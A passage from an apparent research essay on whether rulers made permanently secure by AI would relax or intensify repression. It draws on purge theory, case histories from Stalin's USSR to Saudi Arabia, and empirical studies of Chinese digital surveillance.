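A general who learns that robots will replace his troops in five years is in that last position. Officers might therefore try to remove a ruler who was automating his army, even before he had done anything to them. Sudduth notes that a ruler can sometimes buy off officers who are temporarily strong, but that this fails if the shift in power is large and fast. Automation would be safer for the ruler if it were gradual or if his officers did not notice it.

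Surveillance could produce the opposite situation. If new software stopped officers from plotting but they expected to find ways around it, their chance of success would be low today and higher later, so the ruler would purge them while he could. The transition to permanent security could therefore bring coups or purges, depending on what he automated first.

Once the ruler's security was permanent, both chances would be zero and he would stop purging. He would also give the officers nothing, because he would no longer need to offer them a share. This supports the view that a secure ruler has no need to attack his colleagues, but it applies only to rulers who purge to keep power and wealth.

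Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. They purged their militaries for political reasons in 320 of about 3,200 years of rule. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were unusually safe from another coup for roughly their first three years, probably because the takeover had just shown that enough armed men supported them. They were also more likely than other leaders to purge during roughly their first six years. More generally, leaders purged more, and removed higher-ranking officers, when their estimated risk of a coup was below the usual level for their country.

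The risk estimates come from a statistical model, so they may miss what a leader knew about his own officers. The results still count against the idea that rulers purge their colleagues mainly when they feel most threatened. A drop in danger seems to encourage purges if the ruler expects the danger to return.

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, more than 100 senior officers had lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022. Only one general remained beside President Xi Jinping on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The official reasons, reported in September in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026),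 were that the two men had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes.

Xi was able to remove them without losing power, which fits a model in which rulers purge when officers are too weak to respond. But if his position had been permanently safe, the model would not explain why he removed Zhang, who had seemed to be an ally. Sudduth (2026) suggests in *Double-Edged Swords* that any respected general who stays in a key post for long can build a following, so rulers remove such people before they become dangerous. By this account, Xi still had to remove potential rivals to stay secure after 13 years in power. Corruption may also have been a real reason, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can check the charges.

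Purging the military protects a ruler, at least for a while. Sudduth reports that a purge in the past three years lowers the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13%. But purges have also removed some of China's few commanders with battle experience. When Saddam Hussein realised that he might lose his war with Iran, he stopped purging competent officers and began promoting them. His army fought much better in 1987 and 1988. He had to tolerate capable officers because he needed them to win, but a ruler whose weapons did not need officers could do without them even in wartime.

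## Case histories of regimes that became secure

The cross-national studies cannot easily show whether tighter control is a result of rulers' security or a cause of it. The history of a single regime at least shows the order of events. The seven regimes below all went through a period when their rulers looked very hard to remove. The important facts in each case are what made the rulers secure, which kinds of control they eased or tightened, and how long the change lasted.

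### The Soviet Union under Stalin

Joseph Stalin defeated his last serious rivals in the Communist Party in November 1929. The next year, the police counted 13,754 mass demonstrations in the countryside as the government took over the peasants' farms, but Stalin prevailed. By 1936 nobody inside the Soviet Union could remove him. A new constitution that year gave the vote back to people who had lost it as class enemies, although they could vote only for the party's candidates, and mass terror followed within months.

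*Soviet Repression Statistics* (Ellman, 2002) reports that police records list 682,000 people as shot in 1937 and 1938, and estimates that repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people in those two years. *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (Meduza, 2017) reports more than 1.7 million political arrests between August 1937 and November 1938. Of the 1,966 delegates to the Communist Party's 1934 congress, the police arrested 1,108 and executed 848.

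Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, tried to show that a ruler who cared only about survival could have ordered Stalin's terror. In their model, the ruler falls if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population, so he executes or imprisons people until the share is low enough. A more secure ruler can tolerate a larger share. Because his police sometimes mistake harmless people for enemies, he has to remove more people than he would if he knew exactly who his enemies were.

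As a made-up example, suppose that 10% of people are enemies and the ruler would fall if more than 5% were.

| Share who are enemies | Share he can tolerate | How often the police judge a person correctly | Share of the population he removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Always | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% of the time | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 75% of the time | 25% |
| 10% | 8% | 75% of the time | 12% |
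| 15% | 8% | 75% of the time | 26% |

In the third row, three-quarters of the victims are harmless. In the fourth, the ruler is more secure and removes half as many people. In the last, he is just as secure but believes he has more enemies, and the number of victims goes back up.

Gregory and colleagues think something like the last row happened to Stalin. In 1930 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, still overruled him occasionally, and by 1937 it had stopped meeting formally. But by then he suspected far more people, including party members and factory workers. His police also had worse information. In 1930 they looked for peasants with land and livestock, but in 1937 they looked for hidden enemies and tortured prisoners into naming them. The published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will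 knowingly kill people who are not his enemies.

This explanation could fit almost any number of victims, because it counts as an enemy anyone Stalin thought was one. Gregory and colleagues also waver over how secure he was in 1937. They list that year among his periods of insecurity in one passage, but in another they rate him clearly more secure than he was in 1930.

Stalin may have been both secure and afraid. He had little to fear from his colleagues, but Germany and Japan were a real danger, and he expected them to find helpers inside the country. If so, the Great Terror was a response to fear, as Hume would expect. But that fear does not easily explain why he killed three of his five marshals shortly before a war.

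Better information did not always protect the innocent either. Soviet passports recorded each person's nationality, which made it easier for the police to find Poles, Germans and Latvians, whom Stalin regarded as possible spies. In these "national operations", the police sentenced about 344,000 people and executed 247,000 of them, or 72%. The victims were close to what Arendt called "objective enemies".

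Officials made Stalin's terror larger. In July 1937 the police ministry set quotas of about 76,000 executions and 193,000 prison terms for its main campaign, but by the end it had executed 387,000 people and imprisoned 381,000. Regional police chiefs kept asking for higher quotas, partly because restraint could look like sympathy with the enemy. The Politburo approved increases of 184,000, and the ministry approved another 301,000 on its own. But a single decree stopped the campaign in November 1938, so Stalin could have ended it much earlier.

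### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within weeks his successors began to release prisoners from the camps. On 26 March the police minister, Lavrenty Beria, proposed an amnesty, which the newspapers published the next day. About 1.5 million prisoners, 60% of the total, were freed within three months, according to Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag*. Stibbe and McDermott give a slightly smaller fall, from 2.5 million prisoners to 1.3 million.

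The amnesty covered people serving up to five years, mothers of young children, older prisoners and the incurably ill. Von Geldern's *Prisoners Return* notes that Russians could see it as an old custom, since new tsars had also freed prisoners. More than a million people stayed in the camps, including most of the political prisoners, and many of them revolted, as Gregory recounts in *Lenin's Brain*. Most political prisoners were not released until after February 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress. By 1960 the number of prisoners had fallen to 600,000, according to research reported by eesti.ca (2013).

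One reason for the 1953 amnesty was that the camps lost money. Tikhonov found that officials in the police ministry had been trying to shrink them since the late 1940s. A 1951 plan would have moved 1.8 million prisoners into exile in remote regions, where they would work for low wages, and saved the state 8 billion rubles a year. The head of the camps objected, partly because the plan would have meant rewriting the criminal code, and the ministry dropped it. Two years later the amnesty freed almost exactly the same mix of offenders that the plan would have moved into exile. Tikhonov concludes that the ministry had its own reasons for reform and that Stalin's death gave it the opportunity.

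Cost can explain why the government freed thieves, but not why Soviet leaders stopped killing one another. Georgy Malenkov, Beria and Khrushchev, who shared power at first, had each fallen out of favour with Stalin at some point after the war, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Succession to Stalin*. Stalin had also imprisoned the wives of several of his closest colleagues. Each man could see that either of the others might use Stalin's powers in the same way if he gained them.

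Suppose four men have an equal chance of winning power. Power is worth 100 to the winner if he may shoot the losers and 90 if he may only retire them. A loser's life is worth 20 to him if he is retired and nothing if he is shot. Before they know who will win, the contest is worth 25 to each man if shooting is allowed and 37.5 if it is not, so all four would prefer a rule against it. Stalin had already won, so the rule would only have reduced the value of power to him from 100 to 90.

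Stalin's successors broke the rule at the start. Beria led the first reforms, as McColgan describes in *Stalin is Dead! Examining the Post-Stalin Succession Crisis*, but the others feared him most because he also controlled the secret police. They arrested him in June 1953 and had him shot in December. Tikhonov calls him the last major political figure in Soviet history to be executed.

After that the rule held. By 1957 Khrushchev was fairly secure, according to Siegelbaum's *The Anti-Party Group*. That June, Malenkov and Stalin's old deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov, were among those who tried and failed to remove him. He sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to Kazakhstan to run a power station. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, he signed a statement resigning on health grounds and agreed to live wherever they told him to, as his son Sergei recalls in *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's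 Downfall*.

The clearest case of a harsh dictatorship becoming milder, the Soviet Union after Stalin, depended on the dictator's death and on his successors' need for one another. Khrushchev could not easily have gone back to shooting people, because he owed his victory in 1957 to the party's Central Committee, whose members did not want to be shot themselves. A ruler who never died would remove both causes. His subordinates would have no succession to prepare for, and he would have no reason to accept limits that made sense only for people who might lose power. An AI that went on carrying out a dead ruler's wishes would have much the same effect.

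Some controls tightened even as the camps emptied. Starting in 1958, just after beating his rivals, Khrushchev closed thousands of churches, although churchgoers were no threat to him. In 1962 troops killed more than 20 people during a strike in Novocherkassk. The secret police increasingly relied on prevention, and between 1967 and 1974 they called in more than 120,000 people for warnings. But mass executions did not resume before the Soviet Union ended in 1991.

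### Bulgaria and Iraq

Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist, and Joseph Sassoon, a historian of Iraq, used the regimes' own records to compare communist Bulgaria with Iraq under the Ba'th party. They found that better information let Bulgaria's rulers replace mass repression with surveillance and targeted repression.

Bulgaria's communists took power in September 1944, and within eight months their special courts had sentenced more than 2,700 people to death. By 1962, at least 23,500 people had passed through prison camps. But between 1952 and 1985, courts condemned 478 people to death as public enemies. By then the party and its secret police, State Security, knew much more about who opposed them. They could go after a few individuals, such as the exiled writer Georgi Markov, who was poisoned in London in 1978 by an assassin almost certainly working for State Security.

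Dimitrov has offered another explanation. According to the Wilson Center's *Ensuring Compliance*, he argues that from the 1970s Western pressure over human rights forced Bulgaria to give up harsher methods and reward volunteer informants instead, and that this made the government less able to suppress dissent. If better information made the regime less violent, AI might do the same for other regimes, but if foreign pressure did, the lesson would not apply to a ruler who needed no foreign trade or credit.

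A government can also use information to learn what would keep people content. Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and information* describes how communist regimes used the party, the secret police and confidential reports by journalists to measure discontent. He thinks these regimes did best when they used what they learned to provide welfare, which reduced their need for force.

Bulgaria still used mass repression when it wanted to change people's identity. In the winter of 1984–85 the government forced more than 800,000 ethnic Turks to take Bulgarian names, and troops shot people who protested. More than 300,000 Turks left the country in the summer of 1989. Todor Zhivkov had ruled for three decades when the campaign began, and he knew a great deal about his opponents. But he was trying to abolish a minority's identity, and knowing which individuals opposed him was little help with that. His colleagues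 removed him in November 1989, as communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe.

In Iraq, the Ba'th party took power in 1968 and Saddam Hussein became president in 1979. *Security Organizations during the Baʿth Era* (Sassoon, 2012) attributes the regime's survival largely to its ability to expand and control its security agencies, whose duties deliberately overlapped. The regime also handed out rewards. *Sassoon, Saddam Hussein's Bath Party* (MERIP, 2013), a review of Sassoon's book, notes that many Iraqis led fairly ordinary lives if they kept out of politics, although many others fled.

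The Kurds in the north had no such option. In 1988 Saddam's forces killed somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 of them, destroying villages and using poison gas. In 1991 his forces killed tens of thousands more people while crushing uprisings in the Kurdish north and the mainly Shia south.

Lisa Blaydes's *State of Repression* argues that Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq punished individuals where it could identify them, and whole groups where it could not. It knew much less about the Kurds, who lived in the mountains and spoke another language. Collective punishment strengthened people's loyalty to their own group, which made more enemies for the regime. The war with Iran and swings in the oil price left Saddam with less money to watch people or buy their support.

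Iraq therefore supports Dimitrov and Sassoon with the opposite case, a government that had poor information and used violence more broadly. Iraq's war with Iran, in which some Kurdish parties fought on Iran's side, complicates the comparison. With perfect information, the government might have found the Kurdish fighters without gassing villages, but it might also have found every Kurd, as Stalin's police found the Poles.

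In October 2002, with an American invasion looming, Iraqi officials announced that 100% of voters had approved another term for Saddam Hussein. Days later he declared an amnesty for nearly all prisoners, including political ones. He presumably wanted support for the coming war, and a ruler whom no army could threaten would not have needed that support.

### Singapore

Singapore's ruling party, the People's Action Party, became secure without killing its opponents and then gradually relied less on jailing them. Between 1966 and 2005 the opposition never held more than four seats in parliament. *Calibrated coercion and the maintenance of hegemony in Singapore* (George, 2005) argues that the party learned to use as little force as it needed.

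Singapore's government used more force in its early years. In 1963, shortly before Singapore left British rule, the security forces arrested more than 100 people, mostly on the left. The authorities held one alleged communist, Chia Thye Poh, for more than 25 years. In May 1971 the government detained four senior executives of a Chinese-language newspaper, *Nanyang Siang Pau*, without trial. It accused the English-language *Eastern Sun* of taking communist money, and that paper closed. It then withdrew the licence of the *Singapore Herald*, which was ten months old.

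The government won, but the dispute also hurt it. Students and other readers raised money to save the *Herald*, the remaining staff at *Nanyang Siang Pau* kept protesting in print, and some foreign businessmen worried about the government's willingness to interfere with private companies.

In 1974 a new law made newspaper companies sell their shares to the public and create "management shares", which carry 200 times as many votes as ordinary shares. The government decides who holds these shares, and it gave them to banks and establishment figures, who could choose the top editors. Since 1977 no ordinary shareholder has been able to own more than 3%. The government no longer had to arrest editors, because it could rely on the people who appointed them. George points out that readers who dislike the newspapers now tend to blame the journalists instead of the law.

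The party kept its harsher powers. In 1987 the government detained 22 people without trial under the Internal Security Act over an alleged Marxist conspiracy. The act remains in force, though the government has since used it mainly against suspected terrorists. Politicians have also sued opponents for defamation and bankrupted some. George found that ten years after the internet arrived, the government had not blocked any political websites. Regulation has since tightened. A 2019 law lets ministers order people to post corrections to statements online, and a 2021 law targets foreign influence.

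George's explanation is that force angered voters, frightened investors and made the newspapers less believable, and so less useful to the party. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared a secure ruler to a mafia family that controls a whole neighbourhood. A passing robber takes everything, but the family will still be there next year, so it leaves people enough to keep their businesses going. This is a good argument that security can bring restraint, but it holds only while the ruler depends on what people produce.

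### Taiwan

Taiwan's ruling party went much further than Singapore's and gave up autocracy. The Kuomintang, or KMT, which had lost the Chinese civil war, ruled the island under martial law from 1949. Historians usually estimate that it imprisoned about 140,000 people and executed 3,000 to 4,000, mostly in the 1950s. In 1980 a military court sentenced eight organisers of a human rights rally to terms from twelve years to life.

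In September 1986, opponents of Taiwan's ruling Kuomintang (KMT) founded a party, although martial law forbade it. President Chiang Ching-kuo, who had run the secret police in the 1950s, let it exist. He ended martial law in July 1987 and died the following January. Voters elected an entirely new legislature in 1992 and elected the president directly in 1996. The KMT won both elections, then lost the presidency in 2000 and handed over power.

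In *Conceding and Thriving* (2012), the political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong explain why a party with plenty of capacity to repress would democratize. The party must be strong enough to expect to win free elections, and in Taiwan the KMT could point to decades of economic growth. It must also get a clear warning that its power has peaked, and its leader must decide that democracy offers a more lasting way to stay in power.

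Taiwan's ruling party, the KMT, saw several signs that its power had peaked. The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, the party's vote slipped in the limited elections of the early 1980s, and the opposition drew support from different classes. Slater and Wong expect a ruling party to make concessions soon after its peak, because one that waits too long may become so unpopular that free elections would mean defeat and perhaps revenge.

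The KMT's confidence that it would win made democracy less frightening to the party, but that confidence does not explain why it acted when it did, since it had been at least as confident earlier. Singapore's ruling party won 81 of 87 seats in 2011 with 60% of the vote, its worst share since independence. Slater and Wong wrote the next year that it was ideally placed to concede democracy and thrive. Unlike the KMT, it has not conceded democracy, and in 2025 it won 87 of 97 seats with nearly 66% of the vote. A review of their later book, *From Development to Democracy*, describes strength as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of democratisation.

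The evidence on confidence is also weaker outside Taiwan. Slater and Wong count Indonesia as a success for a strong party, but in the 1999 election the former ruling party came second with 22% of the vote, and President B.J. Habibie lost office. The party later joined every coalition government. Knowing that a party survived makes it easy to overestimate how confident it was.

On this theory, an AI-secured ruler would have the strength to concede but would never be warned that his power was declining. Slater and Wong say that a party is unlikely to concede while it appears to be at the height of its power, and a ruler whom nobody could remove would always be at that height. Democracy also would not give him a more lasting hold on office than he already had. Chiang's age may have mattered too. He was ill, and in 1985 he had said that nobody in his family would succeed him, so he was giving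 up power that he could not have kept for long.

### China since 2012

Xi Jinping became leader of China's Communist Party in November 2012 and has gathered more personal power than any leader since Mao Zedong. In March 2018 the legislature voted by 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidency's two-term limit.

He took over a government that was already good at preventing opposition. The political scientist Minxin Pei traces this ability to the Tiananmen protests of 1989, after which the party decided never again to let a movement grow until the party had to shoot people. In a 2024 interview, Cheung's *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei estimates that the government's mass surveillance programmes cover less than 1% of the population.

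Some controls in China have eased since 2012. In December 2013 the government abolished "re-education through labour", which had allowed the police to lock people up for up to four years without trial. It ended the one-child policy in 2016. The number of executions is a state secret, but outside estimates have also fallen, though the fall began before Xi took office.

Political control in China has tightened. In July 2015 the police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law on Hong Kong that ended most open opposition there.

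Repression has been harshest in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to most Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. Uyghur attackers killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming in March 2014, and a bombing in Xinjiang's capital two months later killed dozens more. The government began an anti-terrorism campaign, and in 2017 it turned to mass detention. Researchers estimate it held a million or more people in camps without trial. Prosecutors in the region charged more than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021. The region's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, during a drive to enforce birth limits and sterilise women.

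Officials said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", but many people remained in prison. The attacks had been real, but a region with less than 2% of China's population could not have brought down the government. The government was also well informed, since Xinjiang was one of the most closely watched places on earth. Dimitrov and Sassoon's finding about Bulgaria would suggest that such a government would make targeted arrests. The campaign looks more like Bulgaria's treatment of its Turks, because officials treated ordinary religious practice as a danger and set out to change how a whole people lived.

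Xi may also have tightened control out of fear. In a speech soon after he took power, he reportedly blamed the Soviet Union's collapse on a party that had lost its convictions and had nobody willing to defend it. He has kept purging his generals, which suggests that he does not feel safe. If he thinks relaxation destroyed the Soviet Union, he sees the threat to his own rule as suppressed rather than gone, and he has a reason to keep control tight however strong he looks from outside.

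Pei does not expect this to change. He says repression is what the party knows best, and it does not trust letting people criticise the government more. If prevention starts to fail, perhaps because a weak economy makes more people unhappy, he expects harsher violence.

### Saudi Arabia since 2017

Mohammed bin Salman eased social rules in Saudi Arabia while increasing political repression. He became crown prince in June 2017, and that November he detained more than 200 princes, ministers and businessmen on corruption charges, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh. The government said it recovered more than $100 billion from them. In 2020 he detained the previous crown prince and one of the king's brothers.

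During the same years, Saudis gained a good deal of personal freedom. The religious police had lost the power to arrest people in 2016. Cinemas reopened in April 2018 after more than three decades, and that June women gained the right to drive. From 2019 women over 21 could get a passport and travel without a male guardian's permission. The share of women in the labour force roughly doubled in five years.

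People who wanted political freedom did much worse. In September 2017 the Saudi authorities arrested dozens of clerics, writers and activists. In May 2018, weeks before the ban on women driving ended, they arrested women who had campaigned against it, and held one of them, Loujain al-Hathloul, for nearly three years. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018. In 2022 an appeal court sentenced a doctoral student, Salma al-Shehab, to 34 years in prison over posts on Twitter. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she went free in 2025. The government executed 146 people in 2017 and at least 345 in 2024, many of them for drug offences.

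Earlier Saudi kings enforced strict social rules partly because they needed the support of the clergy. Once Prince Mohammed was strong enough to jail clerics, he could drop rules that he had no interest in keeping. Of the seven cases, this is the best evidence that security can bring freedom, by letting a ruler do without allies who want to control other people's lives.

Mohammed bin Salman's other reasons for easing the rules would not all apply to an AI-secured ruler. He wanted women in the workforce to make the economy less dependent on oil, and he wanted the approval of a young population. A devout prince could have used the same security to make the rules stricter, as Frederick William II did in Prussia. Mohammed bin Salman has also continued to punish harmless critics. One of them, Salma al-Shehab, had fewer than 3,000 followers on Twitter, and it's hard to believe she endangered the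 monarchy.

### Comparing the cases

| Regime | What made it secure | What eased | What tightened | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1936–38 | Stalin had beaten his rivals and controlled the police | Voting rights, on paper | Executions, arrests and deportations | The mass killing stopped in late 1938, but the camps stayed full until 1953 |
| Soviet Union after 1953 | Leaders who lost power could expect to live | Executions, camps and terror within the party | Police warnings and the closing of churches | Until 1991 |
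| Bulgaria, 1960s to 1989 | Informants, welfare and Soviet backing | Camps and executions | Surveillance, then the forced assimilation of Turks | Until the regime fell |
| Iraq, 1979–2003 | Overlapping security agencies and oil money | Little, until the amnesty of 2002 | Mass killing of Kurds and, in 1991, of Shia | Until the American invasion |
| Singapore since 1971 | Economic growth and election victories | Detention of critics without trial | Control of newspapers, and later of online speech | Yes |
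| Taiwan, 1986–96 | Economic growth and a strong party | Nearly all political controls | Nothing lasting | Yes, even after the party lost power |
| China since 2012 | Prevention of protest, and Xi's personal power | Labour camps and birth limits | Speech, legal activism, and nearly everything in Xinjiang | Yes, so far |
| Saudi Arabia since 2017 | The crown prince's defeat of rival princes and clerics | Social rules, especially for women | Political speech, and the number of executions | Yes, so far |

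These cases cannot show how often secure rulers loosen control, because the cases are famous for what the rulers did. Historians would hardly notice a quiet dictatorship in which nothing changed. Choosing other cases would also give a different impression. In Francisco Franco's Spain, the number of prisoners fell from about 270,000 at the end of 1939 to under 45,000 in 1945, as he became surer of his victory in the civil war. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s and has never closed the country's political prison camps.

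The cases are also not independent. Bulgaria's secret police copied the Soviet Union's, and Xi has studied the Soviet collapse. In most of them, several things changed at once. Saudi Arabia got a young ruler, a new economic plan and a weaker clergy within about two years, so nobody can be sure how much each contributed.

There are also too few cases to test a theory. Gregory and colleagues say that testing their model would take hundreds of episodes of repression, but they had three.

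Stalin's purges in 1937 show that rulers do not always relax control once they have beaten their opponents, and Chiang Ching-kuo's lifting of martial law in Taiwan in 1987 shows that a party able to keep tight control does not always do so. But all the rulers in these cases, like those in the cross-national studies, could still have lost power.

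## Studies of digital surveillance in autocracies

Researchers can already study surveillance, one part of an AI-secured autocracy. China is the best place to study it because the government installed surveillance systems in some areas years before others. By comparing these areas, researchers can see whether officials make more or fewer arrests when they know more about people.

### China's Golden Shield

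In 1998 China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, which would link police databases, identity checks and internet monitoring across the country. In its first phase, local police received a database of residents and a shorter list of people to watch closely. Hotels, internet cafés and stations scanned identity cards. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted their hometown police, who sent officers to stop them. In the late 2000s the ministry began adding street cameras.

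Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) uses the project to test a theory about stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil revenue. Such governments seldom use mass violence, because it damages the economy and provokes more protest, and they cannot afford to buy off citizens one by one. They mostly choose between arresting particular people and providing benefits for everyone, such as welfare and hospitals. A protest needs radicals to organise it and moderates to join it. Moderates are fairly cheap to satisfy, so a government that cannot tell the two apart can still keep most people from protesting by providing decent services. Once it can identify the radicals, arresting them becomes the cheaper option, and it has less reason to spend money on everyone else.

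Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a protest would cost a county's leaders 300, and that welfare generous enough to prevent it costs 100. Arresting the organisers costs 10 but works only if the police find the right people. If the police have a 50% chance of finding them, relying on arrests costs 160 on average, so the leaders pay for welfare. If better records raise the chance to 90%, the average falls to 40 and the leaders switch to arrests, as they would at any chance above 70%.

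Xu points out that a ruler may want to prevent protests even if they could never remove him from power, because disorder hurts the economy he depends on.

The first phase of the project finished in 2005. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures (the level of government above the county) for completing it well. Xu treats these as the early group and the other 280 as the late one. He collected spending records for about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Public security spending rose at much the same pace in both groups at first, then faster in the early group. Comparing the change in each group (difference-in-differences) gives an estimate that the system raised spending by 11.6%. Adjusting instead for each county's spending the year before gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. The budget covers police, prosecutors and courts, so some of the extra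 money may have gone to fighting ordinary crime, and the records end only two years after the early group finished.

In the early group, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. Xu estimates that a county with the system spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security than it otherwise would have, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. The savings were larger than the extra security spending, so they did not all go to the police. Xu notes that county leaders can put what they save into big construction projects, which help their careers.

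To study the cameras, Xu used a list of political prisoners maintained by a commission of the US Congress. He found 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017, most of them for speech, association or spreading information. The ministry and the provinces chose about 660 pilot counties, which completed their camera systems in 2008, 2010 or 2012. These counties each detained about 0.1 more activists a year than the others. The average for all counties was 0.13, so the cameras came close to doubling the number, and the result held when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. The increase is small in absolute terms, at roughly 60 extra detentions a year across all the pilot counties in a country of more than 1.3 billion people, though the list surely misses many.

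Hospital beds also grew more slowly in the counties with cameras, as did harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops. Xu reads the harvests as a sign that officials were spending less on farmers. But the estimated shortfalls, 12% for cotton and 11% for oil crops, are large to attribute to lost goodwill payments. Harvests may instead have lagged because the counties chosen to show off urban cameras were losing farmland faster. The evidence that surveillance reduced benefits is therefore weaker than the evidence that it increased arrests.

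By 2017 the pilot counties and the others were detaining about equal numbers of people. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide, but his data cannot test either explanation. The other counties may also have caught up, since the government was running several more camera programmes by then. If Xu's first explanation is right, the fall in arrests would resemble the fall in violence in Dragu and Lupu's model, where governments shoot fewer people because prevention has worked. Nobody seems to have extended Xu's count of prisoners beyond 2017.

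Better information can also hurt people whom a government would never bother to arrest. Xu gives the example of Venezuela, where in 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It distributed their names through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. These voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The government could not have jailed millions of voters, but the list allowed any official to turn down their job applications.

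### Facial recognition and protest

Xu's spending records end before police could buy facial recognition on any scale. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers the later period, matching 9,267 news reports of protests, public demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with about 28,000 contracts that public security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places and periods differ), police purchases of the software rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Richer or faster-growing places might have had both more protests and more software anyway, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could attribute to the weather. That estimate was nearly twice as large.

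Hume would have expected officials to buy the means of control when they felt threatened. But a police department that bought surveillance software during a period of unrest still has it after the unrest ends, when using it costs very little.

Facial recognition also seems to reduce protest. Weather that usually leads to protests had less effect in prefectures that already owned more of the software. A stock one standard deviation larger cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, though this estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to a half. A larger stock of software and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no difference, which suggests that the reduction didn't come from better-run local governments in general.

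Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. A conference paper of August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, found the same with different data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. It seems that cameras do little to deter people unless the police can use them to identify protesters.

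A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. The purchases also improved the technology. Over two years, companies that won these contracts produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance because it fears protest can therefore make it cheaper for governments that have had no protests. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI, and their figures cannot show why people stayed at home. Some may have been in custody, others may have been frightened, and a few may have got what they wanted.

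### Monitoring the people who monitor

Facial recognition can identify an organiser, but someone still has to go to the organiser's home. In Chinese cities this is often a grid worker, who monitors a small group of households, settles quarrels and reports problems. Grid workers can fail the government through laziness or timidity, much as the security chief in Dragu and Gieczewski's model does by keeping part of his budget for himself.

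The sociologist Han Zhang calls the government's system a "two-layer panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see any inmate at any moment. According to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, a summary from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, one layer monitors the public and the other monitors the grid workers, who must carry phones that track their movements and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Zhang's team studied 51,611 government contracts and found fewer protests in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally. The summary doesn't give the size of the difference, and those cities may also be better organised in other ways that reduce protests.

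If Zhang is right, AI has so far strengthened control partly by making human employees do their jobs. China's government still needs a very large number of them, which leaves some of the old limits on its control in place. Grid workers are also neighbours, so they can warn people or look away, although this is harder when their phones report every missed visit.

The same system also benefits residents. Fieldwork published by the Social Science Research Council describes neighbourhoods that score these workers every month on a ten-point scale and deduct the most points when a resident's complaint grows into collective action. A worker who might lose points over a broken lift has good reason to get it repaired, at least while the government worries about protest.

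### How people respond to being watched

Surveillance by informers makes people resent the government. At its peak, East Germany's Stasi had more than 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers, and its targets could never be sure which of their friends were informers. Xu argues in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* that people mind digital surveillance less because no other person seems to be present.

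He tested this on more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Each read about an issue that affected campus life, in a version that included digital surveillance, surveillance by people, or neither. Surveillance by people reduced the students' trust in one another and their belief in the regime's legitimacy. Digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no clear effect on legitimacy. But both kinds made students less willing to express political views or to protest, largely because they expected fewer others to join in.

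The students were responding to an imagined situation, and those who had just read about digital monitoring may have been careful about criticising the regime in a survey. Xu therefore also studied a real event, the explosions at the port of Tianjin on 12 August 2015, which killed 173 people. Online surveillance and censorship in China then increased tenfold. A national survey of nearly 11,000 people happened to be under way. Those interviewed just after the explosions had less confidence in free speech and in petitioning the government than those interviewed just before, but trusted other people as much. The disaster itself may explain part of the change, but people felt less safe speaking out in provinces that had more of the Golden Shield's pilot counties.

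If these findings are right, digital surveillance silences people as effectively as informers in every office did, but causes much less resentment. That resentment used to limit secret police, so a ruler who relies on software has less reason to stop.

The effect of surveillance may fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. People followed official rules more closely when the surveillance was new, but then they got used to it and reassessed the risk, and adding more surveillance did not restore the early effect. A government that relied on people's fear of being watched would therefore have to punish someone from time to time to maintain it. This weakens the hope that a secure ruler could watch everyone and leave them all alone.

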